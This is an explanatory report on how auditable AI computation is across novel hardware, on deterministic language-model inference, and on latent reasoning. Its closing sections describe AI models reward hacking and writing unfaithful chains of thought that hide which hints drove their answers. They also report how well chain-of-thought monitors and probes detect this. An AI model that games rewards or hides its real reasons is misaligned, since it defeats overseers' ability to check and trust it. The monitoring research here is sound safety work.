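NorthPole's main drawback is its small memory. Each chip has only 224 megabytes, so a model must be spread over many chips. DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, needed 84 cards for a model with 8 billion weights, which would fit on a single H100. They calculate that a model with 120 billion weights would need 440 cards in two racks. Their full rack of 288 cards draws 30 kilowatts. That is about 104 watts per card, including the surrounding servers, compared with the 42 watts each card used in the earlier test.

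None of this makes the computation harder to trace. The weights stay fixed, and adding whole numbers involves no rounding, so the order of the additions doesn't affect the result. For the steps that use 16-bit fractions, the schedule keeps the order the same. A bank could therefore expect a rerun on the chip to repeat the original, provided the server software presented the work in the same way. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) uses NorthPole's results to illustrate how event-driven chips that learn continuously escape existing forms of audit, but NorthPole runs on a clock and doesn't learn while in use. Its results are better evidence that a chip can save a great deal of energy and remain predictable.

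### Chips that learn while they work

Their concern applies better to neuromorphic chips with on-chip learning, such as Intel's Loihi. An artificial neuron on Loihi adds up the weights of the connections through which spikes arrive and sends out a spike if the total passes a threshold. The chip saves energy where no spike arrives, because it has nothing to add there. A chip can use spikes and still be programmable. Aimone (2025), in *Neuromorphic Computing*, argues that neuromorphic machines should count as general-purpose and programmable, despite differing greatly from conventional computers.

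Kashif and colleagues report that Loihi 2 uses about 0.0025 millijoules to recognise a handwritten digit, compared with 10 to 30 millijoules on graphics processors. But Renner, Sheldon and colleagues measured the lower figure on the first Loihi, in *The Backpropagation Algorithm Implemented on Spiking Neuromorphic Hardware* (2021). That figure also excludes the hardware's background power. The whole board drew about 1 watt, which comes to about 0.17 millijoules per digit.

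More importantly, the chip used this little energy only when it was not learning. With learning switched on, it used 0.59 millijoules per digit, about 240 times as much, again excluding background power. The graphics processor, also learning, used 19 millijoules per digit when it handled one digit at a time, 1.9 with 10 at a time, and 0.19 with 100 at a time, which is less than a third of Loihi's figure. Loihi's advantage in learning therefore depends on data arriving piece by piece, as it would in a hearing aid or a small robot.

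A measurement of a different network gives a similar result. *BioGrad* (2021) trained it on Loihi and reports 1.05 millijoules per image, but the board's background power would add about 19 millijoules over the nearly 19 thousandths of a second each image takes. Energy use also depends on accuracy. In measurements that Renner and colleagues collected from other work, IBM's older TrueNorth chip used 400 times as much energy per digit at 99.4% accuracy as at 92.7%.

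In the experiment by Renner and colleagues, spikes on the Loihi chip first pass through 400 input neurons, 400 middle neurons and 10 output neurons, one for each digit. The chip compares the output with the correct answer and sends the error backwards. It then strengthens or weakens connections by making the neurons at both ends fire at the same moment. Each cycle takes 12 steps and about 1.5 milliseconds, and it changes the network slightly. If a bank's chip kept learning from new repayments in this way, it could score the same application 0.58 on Monday and 0.61 on Friday, although nobody had edited the model.

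For a digital chip like Loihi, Kashif and colleagues are too pessimistic in calling such changes inherently difficult to record, freeze or reproduce. The network has 164,000 weights of 8 bits each, and saving all of them after every digit would produce about 9.6 terabytes a day at full speed. But the learning rule is deterministic, so anyone with the starting weights and every input in order should be able to recompute any later state. Storing the inputs would take only about 3 gigabytes a day, because each black-and-white image of 400 pixels takes 50 bytes.

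One reason to let a device learn by itself, for example to adjust to its owner's voice, is that the recordings can stay on the device. Replaying all of that learning would require somebody to keep every recording, which is a drawback for privacy.

Freezing the weights is easier still. An operator could let the chip learn overnight, save and test the new weights, and switch learning off during the day. The measurements suggest this would also save energy, though the chip could not adapt during those hours.

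Kashif and colleagues propose a less demanding log for chips that must keep learning. Many neuromorphic chips can signal whenever they change a connection, so the operator could regularly record the share of connections that have changed. If 820 of the 164,000 weights changed within a period, the share would be 0.5%. A sudden rise could be a sign of new conditions or tampering. The record would not include which weights changed or by how much, so it belongs at the level of an event log. An auditor could tell from it that the model used to refuse the applicant was no longer the one the bank had tested, but not whether the change had hurt her.

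Answers from neuromorphic chips with analog neurons are harder to reproduce because each neuron's response shifts with temperature and neighbouring neurons differ. Engineers can measure the neurons at several temperatures and train weights that work across the whole range. This makes the chip's answers more reliable but does not make them identical.

### Networks that assemble themselves

In *Exploring the landscapes of "computing"*, Jaeger (2020) expects that non-digital devices may need individual training, as in Hinton's mortal computation. Nanowire networks are an extreme case. Researchers make them by placing a drop of liquid containing tiny wires on an insulating surface. The wires settle at random and touch where they cross, so every network has its own layout. Electrical signals change how well the crossings conduct and can even break or reconnect wires. These changes leave a short-lived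 trace of recent inputs in the network.

Researchers mostly use such a network as a black box, in a method called reservoir computing. They feed in a signal, measure the voltages at several points, and train only a simple weighted sum of those readings. They leave the network itself unchanged, and it spreads the inputs out so that the sum can tell them apart. Experimenters have used this method to recognise images and, with the help of a more conventional chip, speech. As of 2023, Rager and Webster knew of no method that trained a network purely by changing its wires and crossings, and they regard the lack of such control as the main obstacle to practical use.

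Part of the expected saving is in manufacturing, because a random tangle needs neither a cleanroom nor precise patterning. Rager and Webster also estimate that it uses about 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation, a hundredth of the figure for a graphics processor. This estimate is very rough. They had no data for repeated pulses, so they divided the energy of a single 10-millisecond pulse by the number of junctions. An operation in a junction also differs from an arithmetic operation on a chip. From a simulation of digit recognition, they infer that one junction operation may be equivalent to about ten arithmetic operations, but they warn that the ratio could differ for other tasks. Nobody has yet shown a hundredfold saving on a complete, useful task.

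The final weighted sum is ordinary arithmetic, so a bank that stored the voltage readings could recompute a score from them exactly. It could not recompute what happened inside the network, because researchers can take readings at only a limited number of ports, and the example that Rager and Webster use has about 160 million nodes. Repeating the application would not help much, because the state of the wires also depends on earlier applications. The bank would need to repeat those earlier signals too, on the same physical network, and the attempt could still fail if a wire had broken in the meantime. Jaeger expects many brain-like machines to respond to a continuous stream of input like this, instead of finishing one task and starting afresh.

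A sufficiently detailed simulation would solve this problem, but Rager and Webster point out that simulating physical systems at scale is often not feasible. Better instruments might still make more of the network visible. The record is missing here for practical reasons, whereas in a quantum computer the laws of physics prevent it from being made.

### Quantum computers

A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, has a number called an amplitude for each of its two possible values, 0 and 1. Measuring the qubit gives one of these values, with a probability equal to the square of that value's amplitude. (Amplitudes can be complex numbers, but simple examples don't need them.) Because amplitudes can be negative, two routes to the same result can cancel out. Programmers arrange quantum programs so that the routes to wrong answers mostly cancel out.

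The smallest example uses a standard operation called the Hadamard gate. It turns a 0 into a state with an amplitude of 0.71 for both 0 and 1, and a 1 into a state with amplitudes of 0.71 for 0 and −0.71 for 1. If a program applies the gate twice to a qubit that starts at 0, one route to a final 1 has an amplitude of 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.5, and the other has 0.71 × (−0.71), or about −0.5. These amplitudes cancel, so the result is always 0.

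If an auditor measures the qubit between the two gates to log its state, the reading is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the qubit stays in the state that was read. The other route is gone, so nothing is left to cancel, and the result after the second gate is 0 only half the time instead of every time.

Copying the qubit and measuring the copy doesn't work either. A device that correctly copied a 0 and a 1 would turn the in-between state into a linked pair of qubits that always show the same value, rather than two separate copies. Physicists call this limit the no-cloning theorem.

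An auditor could instead run the program many times, stop it at the same step each time and measure. The auditor would then have an estimate of the state the program should pass through at that step, but no record of the run that produced the disputed answer. The effort also grows very fast with the number of qubits, since a general state of 10 qubits, with noise included, takes about a million numbers to describe. An ordinary computer can simulate small programs in full detail, but storing the amplitudes of 50 qubits would take about 18 million gigabytes.

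Quantum computers need fewer steps than ordinary computers, but only on some problems. To find one marked item among a million unsorted ones, an ordinary computer checks half a million on average, while a standard quantum method takes about 800 steps. For factoring, the advantage over the best known ordinary methods grows much faster as the numbers get larger. According to *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, quantum computers don't expand the set of problems that computers can solve, but they may change which ones can be solved efficiently. Taking fewer steps doesn't necessarily use less electricity, because many designs need cooling to near absolute zero and a lot of control equipment.

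The outcomes vary because measurement is random, with no seed to replay it from, and because heat and stray fields disturb the qubits. Error correction handles many of these disturbances by measuring whether groups of qubits still agree, without measuring the values they hold. These measurements produce a useful log of the errors found, but not of the computation itself.

The operator can also keep the program, the settings and the outcomes. Rerunning the program can then check how often each outcome occurs, but it can't confirm an individual result. If a program should give a certain answer 70% of the time, 1,000 runs should produce it roughly 670 to 730 times, and a count of 500 would mean something was wrong. Factoring hardly needs this test, because anyone can check the factors by multiplying them.

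### Savings and surviving records

The savings below come from different tasks and cover different parts of each machine, so they cannot be ranked. Whether a person can follow the reasons for a result depends on the model rather than the hardware it runs on.

| Hardware | Saving | Source of variation | Surviving record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analog in-memory chip | Potentially about 100-fold in energy and speed, as estimated by Rager and Webster | Mismatched devices, noise, drift | Inputs and outputs, event log, intended weights, and layer results if stored; replay is only approximate |
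| NorthPole (digital, fixed weights) | 2.2 to 73 times as many tokens per joule, depending on the graphics processor and its setting | Almost none on the chip itself | Enough to replay, and intermediate states by rerunning |
| Loihi with on-chip learning | About 32 times less energy than a graphics processor learning from one digit at a time; about 3 times more than one learning from 100 | Weights that change with each input | Enough to replay, if someone keeps the starting weights and every input in order |
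| Nanowire network | Perhaps 100-fold per operation, and cheaper manufacture; not shown for a complete task | Unique layout, and wires altered by earlier signals | Inputs and outputs, event log, readings at the ports, and the final weighted sum |
| Quantum computer | Far fewer steps on some problems; no general saving of energy | Random measurement and hardware errors | Program, outcomes and error log; reruns test frequencies, and nobody can log the intermediate states without disturbing them |

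## What does it cost to make a language model run the same way twice?

Language models run on ordinary digital chips, which have none of the noise of an analog grid, yet the same prompt can still get different answers. Some of this variation is deliberate. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the server usually picks one at random, favouring those with high scores. If an operator switches off the random choice, the server always takes the highest-scoring token, and the answer should never change. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested this by sending a model with 235 billion weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with the random choice switched off. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the model gave 80 different answers. They first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 answers gave the physicist's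 birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

### Why a busy server adds differently

The variation starts with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. It calculates (1000 − 1000) + 0.1 as 0 + 0.1, which is 0.1. But in 1000 + (−1000 + 0.1), the sum in brackets is −999.9, which has four digits, so the computer rounds it to −1000 and the total is 0. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the total. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose exact total is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

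A language model can give different answers to the same prompt because the number of requests that the server handles together changes the order in which the graphics processor (GPU) adds numbers. A common explanation was that the GPU splits its sums among many cores, which finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab showed that the calculations a language model needs to produce an answer don't depend on which core finishes first. Repeating one large multiplication 1,000 times gave the same bits every time.

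Servers process requests in batches so that the chip can use each weight it fetches from memory for many users at once. The small programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU, called kernels, divide up the work according to batch size. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CORUN*, illustrate this with two cores and rows of four numbers, one row per request. With one request, each core adds half of the row so that neither sits idle, and the result is (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, each core takes whole rows and adds each from left to right. If a row is 500, 500, −1000, 0.1 and the computer keeps three significant digits, a request on its own gets 1000 + (−1000), which is 0, because −1000 + 0.1 rounds to −1000. The same request in a batch of four gets 0 + 0.1, which is 0.1.

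Other users' requests affect this sum only through the shape of the batch, not through their words. A server that received the same requests at the same moments would repeat its answers exactly. In that sense it is deterministic, but a customer cannot know how many other people were using it.

Such tiny differences usually have no effect, because one token has a clearly higher score than the rest. They can change the model's choice when two tokens almost tie. The model then computes every later token from text that includes the changed one, so the rest of the answer can differ too. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busier server. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, almost none of the tokens at the same position matched.

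Sometimes the conclusion changes as well as the wording. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Detent* that changing only the load on a server changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%). If the bank used a language model to read applicants' letters and reply "approve" or "refuse", a borderline applicant's loan could depend on how busy the server was.

### Always adding in the same order

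Thinking Machines Lab addressed this by writing "batch-invariant" kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Only three kinds of operation in a standard language model involve long sums. Attention, in which the model combines information from all the earlier tokens, is the hardest of these to make batch-invariant. An ordinary kernel divides those tokens among as many cores as it can usefully occupy, for example splitting 1,000 tokens into four groups of 250. The batch-invariant kernel always uses groups of 256, so it splits the same tokens into three full groups and one of 232, however busy the server is. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

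The batch-invariant versions were also slower. On one GPU running a model with 8 billion weights, vLLM, a free program for serving language models, took 26 seconds to handle 1,000 short requests in its usual mode. It took 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel. The widely quoted slowdown of 61.5% is the increase from 26 to 42 seconds. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) describes it as a loss of throughput, but the server handled only about 38% fewer requests per second.

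Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) presented a deterministic mode for SGLang, another serving program. Deterministic runs took 34% longer on average with the two faster attention kernels, reducing throughput by about 26%. The tests used fewer and much longer requests than Thinking Machines Lab's, so the drop in slowdown from 61.5% to 34% can't be attributed to progress alone. LMSYS still recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results, and hoped to bring the slowdown below 20%.

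The slowdown can be much larger on a shared server, because all the requests in a batch go through the same kernels. In tests by Gond and colleagues, ten ordinary requests together produced 845 tokens per second, and an eleventh raised the total to 931. When the eleventh needed a repeatable answer, the total fell to about 415, a drop they put at 56%.

Slower kernels also lengthen queues. With 12 requests arriving per second, SGLang's deterministic mode raised the median time to complete a request from 2.15 to 4.64 seconds. With 18 per second, it rose from 2.84 to 10.6 seconds.

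### Checking afterwards or padding the batch

Gond and colleagues' system, LLM-42, generates text quickly and corrects it afterwards. The server first processes the prompt in a way that doesn't depend on other users' prompts, which makes the first token repeatable. It then generates the next few dozen tokens in the ordinary fast way, in whatever batch is running.

Before the user sees these tokens, the same model processes them again in a group of fixed size, so that the additions always happen in the same order. This check gives the correct token for each position. Suppose the fast run produced "the applicant's income is", and the check also produces "the applicant's" but then gives "debts" as the next word. The server keeps "the applicant's debts", discards the rest and continues from there. It also replaces the intermediate numbers stored for the accepted tokens with those from the check,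 because later tokens depend on them.

Checking tokens is faster than writing them because they already exist and the chip can process them at the same time. Checking longer stretches takes less time per token but wastes more work when there is a mismatch. In one test, the extra work came to about 7% with stretches of 32 tokens and 46% with stretches of 256. LLM-42 therefore checks short stretches from several requests at once. In the test with eleven requests, it produced 911 tokens per second, 2% below the ordinary mode, because ten of the eleven needed no checking.

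Zhao and colleagues designed the CoRun system for jobs in which every answer must be repeatable. It processes each prompt by itself, then generates tokens in batches of a fixed size, such as 256 places, filling any empty places with blanks. Most standard kernels add numbers in the same order for every place in a batch of a given size, so a request's position and neighbours don't affect its result. CoRun can therefore use these fast kernels for most of the work and needs special treatment for only a few operations.

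On three large models, CoRun produced 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode, which had lost up to 74% of the usual throughput. But when only one request was active, CoRun was slower than the batch-invariant mode if its batch had more than 64 places, because nearly all its work was processing blanks. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the layout of the batch and keeps the standard kernels, but doesn't guarantee the same result if the batch size changes.

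The two teams got different results for LLM-42's speed when every request needs determinism. Gond and colleagues found it faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in all but one of their tests, while Zhao and colleagues found it slower than the batch-invariant mode they compared it with. The choice of model may explain part of the difference. Zhao and colleagues found that LLM-42 had to discard 18% of its fast tokens with a model of 8 billion weights, but 45% with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many parts. They suggest that a rounding difference can send a token to different parts of such a model, which then does a different calculation altogether.

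### Deterministic modes that still vary

An operator who switches on a deterministic mode might expect it to cover everything the server does. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested this for vLLM and SGLang. They compared the complete lists of token scores bit by bit, while varying four things:

- the other requests in the batch
- the size of the pieces in which the server processed a long prompt
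- whether the server reused stored results from an earlier request with the same opening
- whether the model was writing a text or reading the same text back as part of a prompt

Three of the four deterministic configurations passed every test on Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights), but all four failed some comparisons of every kind on Gemma 3 (4 billion weights). In one configuration of vLLM's batch-invariant mode, scores stayed identical after the batch changed in 193 of 296 comparisons, compared with 70 in the ordinary mode.

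Qin and colleagues say that these mismatches are not necessarily bugs, because the modes may never have come with a guarantee against them. A difference in the last bit of a score rarely changes a word. But differences between writing and reading matter for an audit, because the quick way to check a long answer is to feed it back to the model all at once instead of having the model write it again token by token. With one of SGLang's attention kernels, only 3 of 384 comparisons between the two methods on Llama matched, so an auditor who needed every bit to agree would have to have the model write the answer again.

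The Vosti system chooses its kernels before it starts and never changes them to suit the load. It reuses stored results only when all the tokens that led to them are identical. A computer-checked proof shows that scheduling and storage cannot affect the scores, provided the compiler and the chip work as the proof assumes. The proof of the serving software is about 65,000 lines long, while the software itself is 14,000 lines.

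Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It generates tokens 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode. However, it is slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and so far works only on a single GPU.

### What an auditor can do with an exact repeat

With bitwise determinism, an auditor can replay the refused application. If the bank rents the model from another firm, the replay can show whether that firm ran the model it charged for or a cheaper one. An exact match on a long answer is strong evidence that it ran the right model. A match on the single word "refuse" is weaker evidence because many models would have given that answer, so the auditor would want to compare the scores as well.

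Determinism also makes what-if tests reliable. On an ordinary server, raising an applicant's income might seem to turn a refusal into an approval when the real cause was a change in the server's load.

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that relies on such replays. For every answer, the operator signs a receipt that lists the model and GPU type and includes digital fingerprints of the request and output. Anyone who doubts the answer can ask for a rerun, and the operator loses a deposit if the results differ.

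Every fingerprint matched in 10,000 runs on Nvidia's H100 processors. Alves and colleagues, who developed the system, report that determinism added 1.8% to response times. They measured this with batches of eight requests on one type of GPU, with all software versions fixed, a much easier setting than a large shared service.

The fixed hardware is essential. When Alves and colleagues compared an H100 with the older A100, none of the results matched. Changing the software can also change the results. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) points out that two sets of kernels can each repeat their own results perfectly and still produce different results from each other. To replay a refusal after five years, a bank therefore has to keep the model, the old kernels and drivers, and a working GPU of the right type.

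Getting the same answer twice doesn't explain the answer. The woman whose loan the bank refused would learn that the model refuses her every time, but not why. Repeatability also doesn't show that the answer is right. Qin and colleagues note that a server that gave every token a score of zero would be perfectly deterministic.

Determinism can hide how close a decision was. The 992 to 8 split over Feynman's birthplace showed that two continuations were nearly tied. If all 1,000 answers had been identical, the model would have seemed certain. An auditor can still detect a near tie by replaying the run and reading the scores for each continuation.

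### A lasting trade-off or an engineering gap?

The measurements of cost come from different models, machines and workloads:

| System | What the developers measured | Change from the ordinary mode |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab's kernels, September 2025 | Total time for 1,000 short requests on one GPU | 61.5% longer |
| SGLang's deterministic mode, September 2025 | Total time for 256 long requests on one GPU | 34% longer on average |
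| EigenAI, January 2026 | Response time with batches of eight | 1.8% longer |
| LLM-42, January 2026 | Tokens per second when one request in eleven needs determinism | 2% lower |
| CoRun, August 2026 | Time to write one token for each of 32 requests | 68% longer |
| Detent, November 2026 | Time per token on four GPUs | 4% to 17% longer |

Detent provides the strongest evidence that the slowdown from determinism is shrinking, because Xin and colleagues ran it on the same machines as the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang. Those modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the ordinary ones. That slowdown is far larger than the 34% that LMSYS measured, but the models were larger and ran on four GPUs at once.

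According to Detent, many fast kernels already add in the same order whatever the batch size. Results can still vary because the serving program switches between kernels, or changes their settings, as the load changes. Detent finds the smallest set of choices it must hold fixed to prevent this, then tests which fixed values are fastest for the expected traffic. The tuning takes minutes, but it has to match the traffic, because settings tuned for one type can take more than four times as long on another.

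These results suggest that better engineering could remove most of the overhead, at least on fixed hardware. Hatta reached the same view earlier in 2026, calling exact reproducibility "a tractable engineering problem". The overhead should also be small because a sum can keep the same order of addition even when a different number of cores does the work. Qin and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V4, a Chinese language model whose developers wrote two attention kernels, one for a full chip and one for a partly empty chip. Both add in the same order, so the server can switch between them and get bit-identical results.

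Some slowdown will probably remain, because restricting the order of addition rules out arrangements that might have been faster. But ordinary servers don't always use the fastest arrangement either. In one test with long prompts and short answers, CoRun was faster than vLLM's ordinary mode, because keeping prompts separate happened to let the GPU work more efficiently.

Upkeep may turn out to be a bigger burden than the lost speed, because engineers have to repeat some of the work for each new type of model or chip. At launch, SGLang's deterministic mode didn't support mixture-of-experts models and was reliable on at most two GPUs. Detent has to work out its fixed choices again for every new version of the serving software. Developers also increasingly use AI agents to write faster kernels, and *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) warns that the usual tests for such kernels check only that the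 results are close to a reference. A new kernel could pass those tests and still give different bits in different batches.

AI developers have reasons besides audits to work on deterministic kernels. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers on a serving program, and a separate training program adjusts the model's weights according to how good the answers were. If the two programs round differently, the trainer is in effect correcting a slightly different model from the one that wrote the answers. Xin and colleagues found that a standard trainer reproduced the probabilities of only 1% to 48% of the tokens bit for bit. In one of their experiments, training collapsed with the ordinary kernels and stayed stable with Detent. Much of the money for deterministic kernels may therefore come from people who want better models and have no interest in audits.

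A bank that only needs to replay past decisions might not have to slow its server. In principle, the server could keep its fast kernels and log the size and layout of every batch. An auditor could later rebuild the batch that contained a given request, with dummy requests in place of the others, and most kernels would add numbers in the original order. The log would be small compared with the model's intermediate numbers. The bank could reconstruct each decision this way, but two applicants who sent identical letters might still get different answers if the letters ran in different batches.

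## What is lost when a language model stops reasoning in words?

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This chain of thought is closer to an explanation than an exact replay, and it is the nearest a language model comes to the highest level of record, reasons a person can follow. But writing it takes time and electricity, so researchers are building models that carry out the steps in internal numbers instead, which they call latent reasoning.

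### A useful but unreliable record

Suppose the bank asks a language model to decide on the refused loan. Its chain of thought might state that the applicant earns 2,400 euros a month, pays 1,100 on existing debts and would pay 390 on the new loan, which leaves 910, less than the 1,000 the bank requires. An employee can check each step and would notice if the model had used the wrong income.

Developers also read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025), one language model monitored the reasoning that another, o3-mini, produced while writing software. The monitor looked for reward hacking, which means getting a good score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. Reading the reasoning could work far better than watching only actions and outputs, even when the monitor was the weaker model.

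But a chain of thought can leave out whatever decided the answer. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes early experiments in which models often followed hints added to questions, even though the hints did not appear in their chains of thought. Researchers therefore measure both faithfulness, which is how far a written chain of thought reflects what determined the answer, and monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect properties of a model's behaviour from it. Suppose the applicant's postcode mattered most to the bank's model, but its chain of thought included the postcode only in passing and gave her debts as the reason. The chain would be unfaithful, but an auditor reading it could still notice the postcode.

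Reasoning in words takes a lot of computing because the model runs through its layers again for every token it writes, and a chain of reasoning can take thousands of tokens. At 50 tokens per second, 2,000 tokens of reasoning delay the answer by 40 seconds. Most of those tokens only keep the text fluent, while a few require difficult planning, yet the model uses nearly the same amount of computing for each. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason to stop reasoning in words.

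### How Coconut reasons

The Coconut method changes one step in how a language model works. An ordinary model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through its layers, which produce another list, the last hidden state. The model uses the last hidden state to choose the next token, which is the only new input to the next step.

Coconut skips the choice of a token while the model is reasoning:

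1. The model reads the question and a marker that switches it to latent mode.
2. It feeds its last hidden state straight back in, in place of the next token.
3. It repeats this a fixed number of times, for example six for school arithmetic.
4. A second marker switches it back to words, and it writes the answer.

A hidden state can hold much more information than a token. One token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most 16 bits, whereas a hidden state in the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 768 numbers, or 12,288 bits at 16 bits per number. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) make a similar comparison in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, but warn that noise and irrelevant patterns can use some of this capacity.

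To learn latent reasoning, the model first trains on ordinary written chains of thought. Latent steps then replace the first written step, then the first two, until no written steps remain. The model is scored only on the remaining text, so it isn't trained to make latent steps resemble the sentences they replaced. Chen and colleagues found that latent reasoners trained on answers alone, without this gradual replacement, did no better than models that didn't reason at all, because the training signal became too weak at the later steps.

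Coconut produces its latent steps one at a time. Other methods refine all of them together or do the extra computation inside the model's layers, according to *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026).

The bank could easily keep Coconut's intermediate states, since six of them take about 9 kilobytes at two bytes per number. If the model were served deterministically, the bank could also replay the decision. Unlike a nanowire network or a quantum computer, a latent reasoner on an ordinary chip can leave a complete numerical record, but an employee could not read that record as they could read reasoning written in words.

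### Better at search, worse at arithmetic

Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GPT-2 with school arithmetic and with a search task, in which the model had to find a path through a network of invented facts.

| Method | School arithmetic: correct (tokens) | Search task: correct (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% (25.0) | 77.5% (49.4) |
| Coconut | 34.1% (8.2) | 97.0% (14.2) |
| Coconut's training schedule, but no latent steps | 21.6% (2.3) | 95.5% (8.2) |
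| No reasoning | 16.5% (2.2) | 76.7% (8.2) |

One search problem shows how latent steps might help. The model had to start from "Alex" and choose among four made-up categories. When Hao and colleagues made it switch to words after one latent step, it assigned the highest probability, 0.33, to "lempus". After two steps, it assigned 0.87 to "rorpus", which belongs under a different first choice. A model reasoning in words would have had to choose at the first step, and would probably have chosen the wrong category.

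*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Zou, Xiong and Liu, February 2026) proposes a mathematical explanation for the contrast between 97.0% and 34.1%. Choosing a word works like rounding. If a hidden state holds a slightly distorted version of the number 60, writing "60" removes the distortion, but a model that reasons without words passes it on to the next step. In the paper's formula, the expected squared error after M steps is (1 − L²ᴹ)/(1 − L²) times the error from one step, where L is the factor by which a step multiplies differences in its input. After six steps, the expected squared error is 3.8 times that of one step if L is 0.9, and 10.2 times if L is 1.1.

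These are better read as upper limits, because L is the most a step can enlarge a difference. The matching guarantee for written reasoning covers only errors too small to change the chosen word, so it is true almost by definition. A larger error, or a small one when two words are nearly tied, can still change the word and make the reasoning that follows wrong.

The 97.0% is also weaker evidence for latent reasoning than it looks. A model trained on the same schedule without latent steps scored 95.5%, so nearly all of the improvement on the search task came from the schedule. Latent steps helped much more in arithmetic, raising the score from 21.6% to 34.1%, though written reasoning still scored higher.

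The gap in arithmetic between written and latent reasoning has since narrowed. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared newer methods on a Llama model with 1 billion weights. The model solved 61.9% of the problems with written reasoning, about 56% with each of two kinds of latent reasoning, and 25.5% when it answered directly. On common-sense questions, direct answers were the most accurate, so neither form of reasoning was worth the extra computation.

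Existing methods typically use only around 10 latent steps, according to *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026). Adding more doesn't reliably help. *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* (2026) found that running all the planned steps can lose a better answer the model had reached earlier.

Hao expected latent reasoning to need more time and research before it became mainstream, according to a Quanta Magazine article quoted in a 2025 forum post, *Popular science article in Quanta Mag article on "Reasoning in Latent Space"*. The experiments here still use small research models, and no major developer appears to have announced the release of a model that reasons mainly this way.

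### Turning hidden states back into words

The simplest way to read a latent step is to calculate which token the hidden state would have produced, a calculation Coconut skips. Researchers call this method the logit lens. Hao and colleagues found that the first latent step in an arithmetic problem often decoded to a number the calculation needed.

Ferreira and colleagues had similar success with arithmetic but not with common-sense questions, where the logit lens produced mostly short, unreadable fragments. One of their models, SIM-CoT, had a decoder trained to reconstruct each written step from the matching latent one. On the common-sense questions, this decoder repeated a pattern beginning with "People" regardless of the question.

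Chen and colleagues trained one decoder to recover written steps from the hidden states of several models. The more steps the decoder could recover from a model, the more accurate that model tended to be. This suggests that latent reasoning can be both readable and accurate, at least while models learn it from written examples. A model that developed its own way of reasoning might be accurate even if the decoder could recover nothing from it.

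A plausible decoding also doesn't prove that the model used what the decoder found. Researchers can test this by swapping hidden states between problems and checking whether the answers get worse. *CALR* (2026) reports a system in which such swaps barely changed accuracy, even though the system needed those states to work. The states can hardly have held much reasoning about the particular problem. If the bank's model behaved like this, a sentence decoded from its hidden states would not explain the refusal.

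### Monitoring a model that writes nothing

Ferreira and colleagues tested whether latent reasoning also makes misbehaviour harder to detect. They gave models the same question with and without a hint, such as a user's remark that the answer was probably 1020. A model counted as relying on the hint if it switched to the hinted answer. The hints were always correct, because a monitor could catch a model following a wrong hint just by checking its answer. The researchers also trained the models to exploit hints, since some rarely did so on their own.

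They then compared several monitors, which were given only the run with the hint. Some were language models that had learned to judge the written reasoning, the answer or the decoded latent steps. Another was a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the model's internal numbers while the model writes its answer. The scores below give the chance that a monitor rates a random case of hint-following as more suspicious than a random innocent case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The latent reasoner in the table is CODI, which learns by imitating its own written reasoning.

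| Reasoner and what the monitor reads | Arithmetic, familiar set | Arithmetic, new set | Common-sense questions, familiar set | Common-sense questions, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written: reasoning and answer | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written: internal numbers | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Latent: answer only | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Latent: decoded steps | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
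| Latent: internal numbers | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |

In arithmetic, written reasoning helped show when a model had relied on the hint, because the reasoning often contradicted the answer. The answer disagreed with the last calculated step 79% of the time when the model relied on the hint, compared with 4% when it didn't. On the common-sense questions, a model could easily write a plausible case for whatever the hint suggested, so its reasoning revealed little about whether it had relied on the hint.

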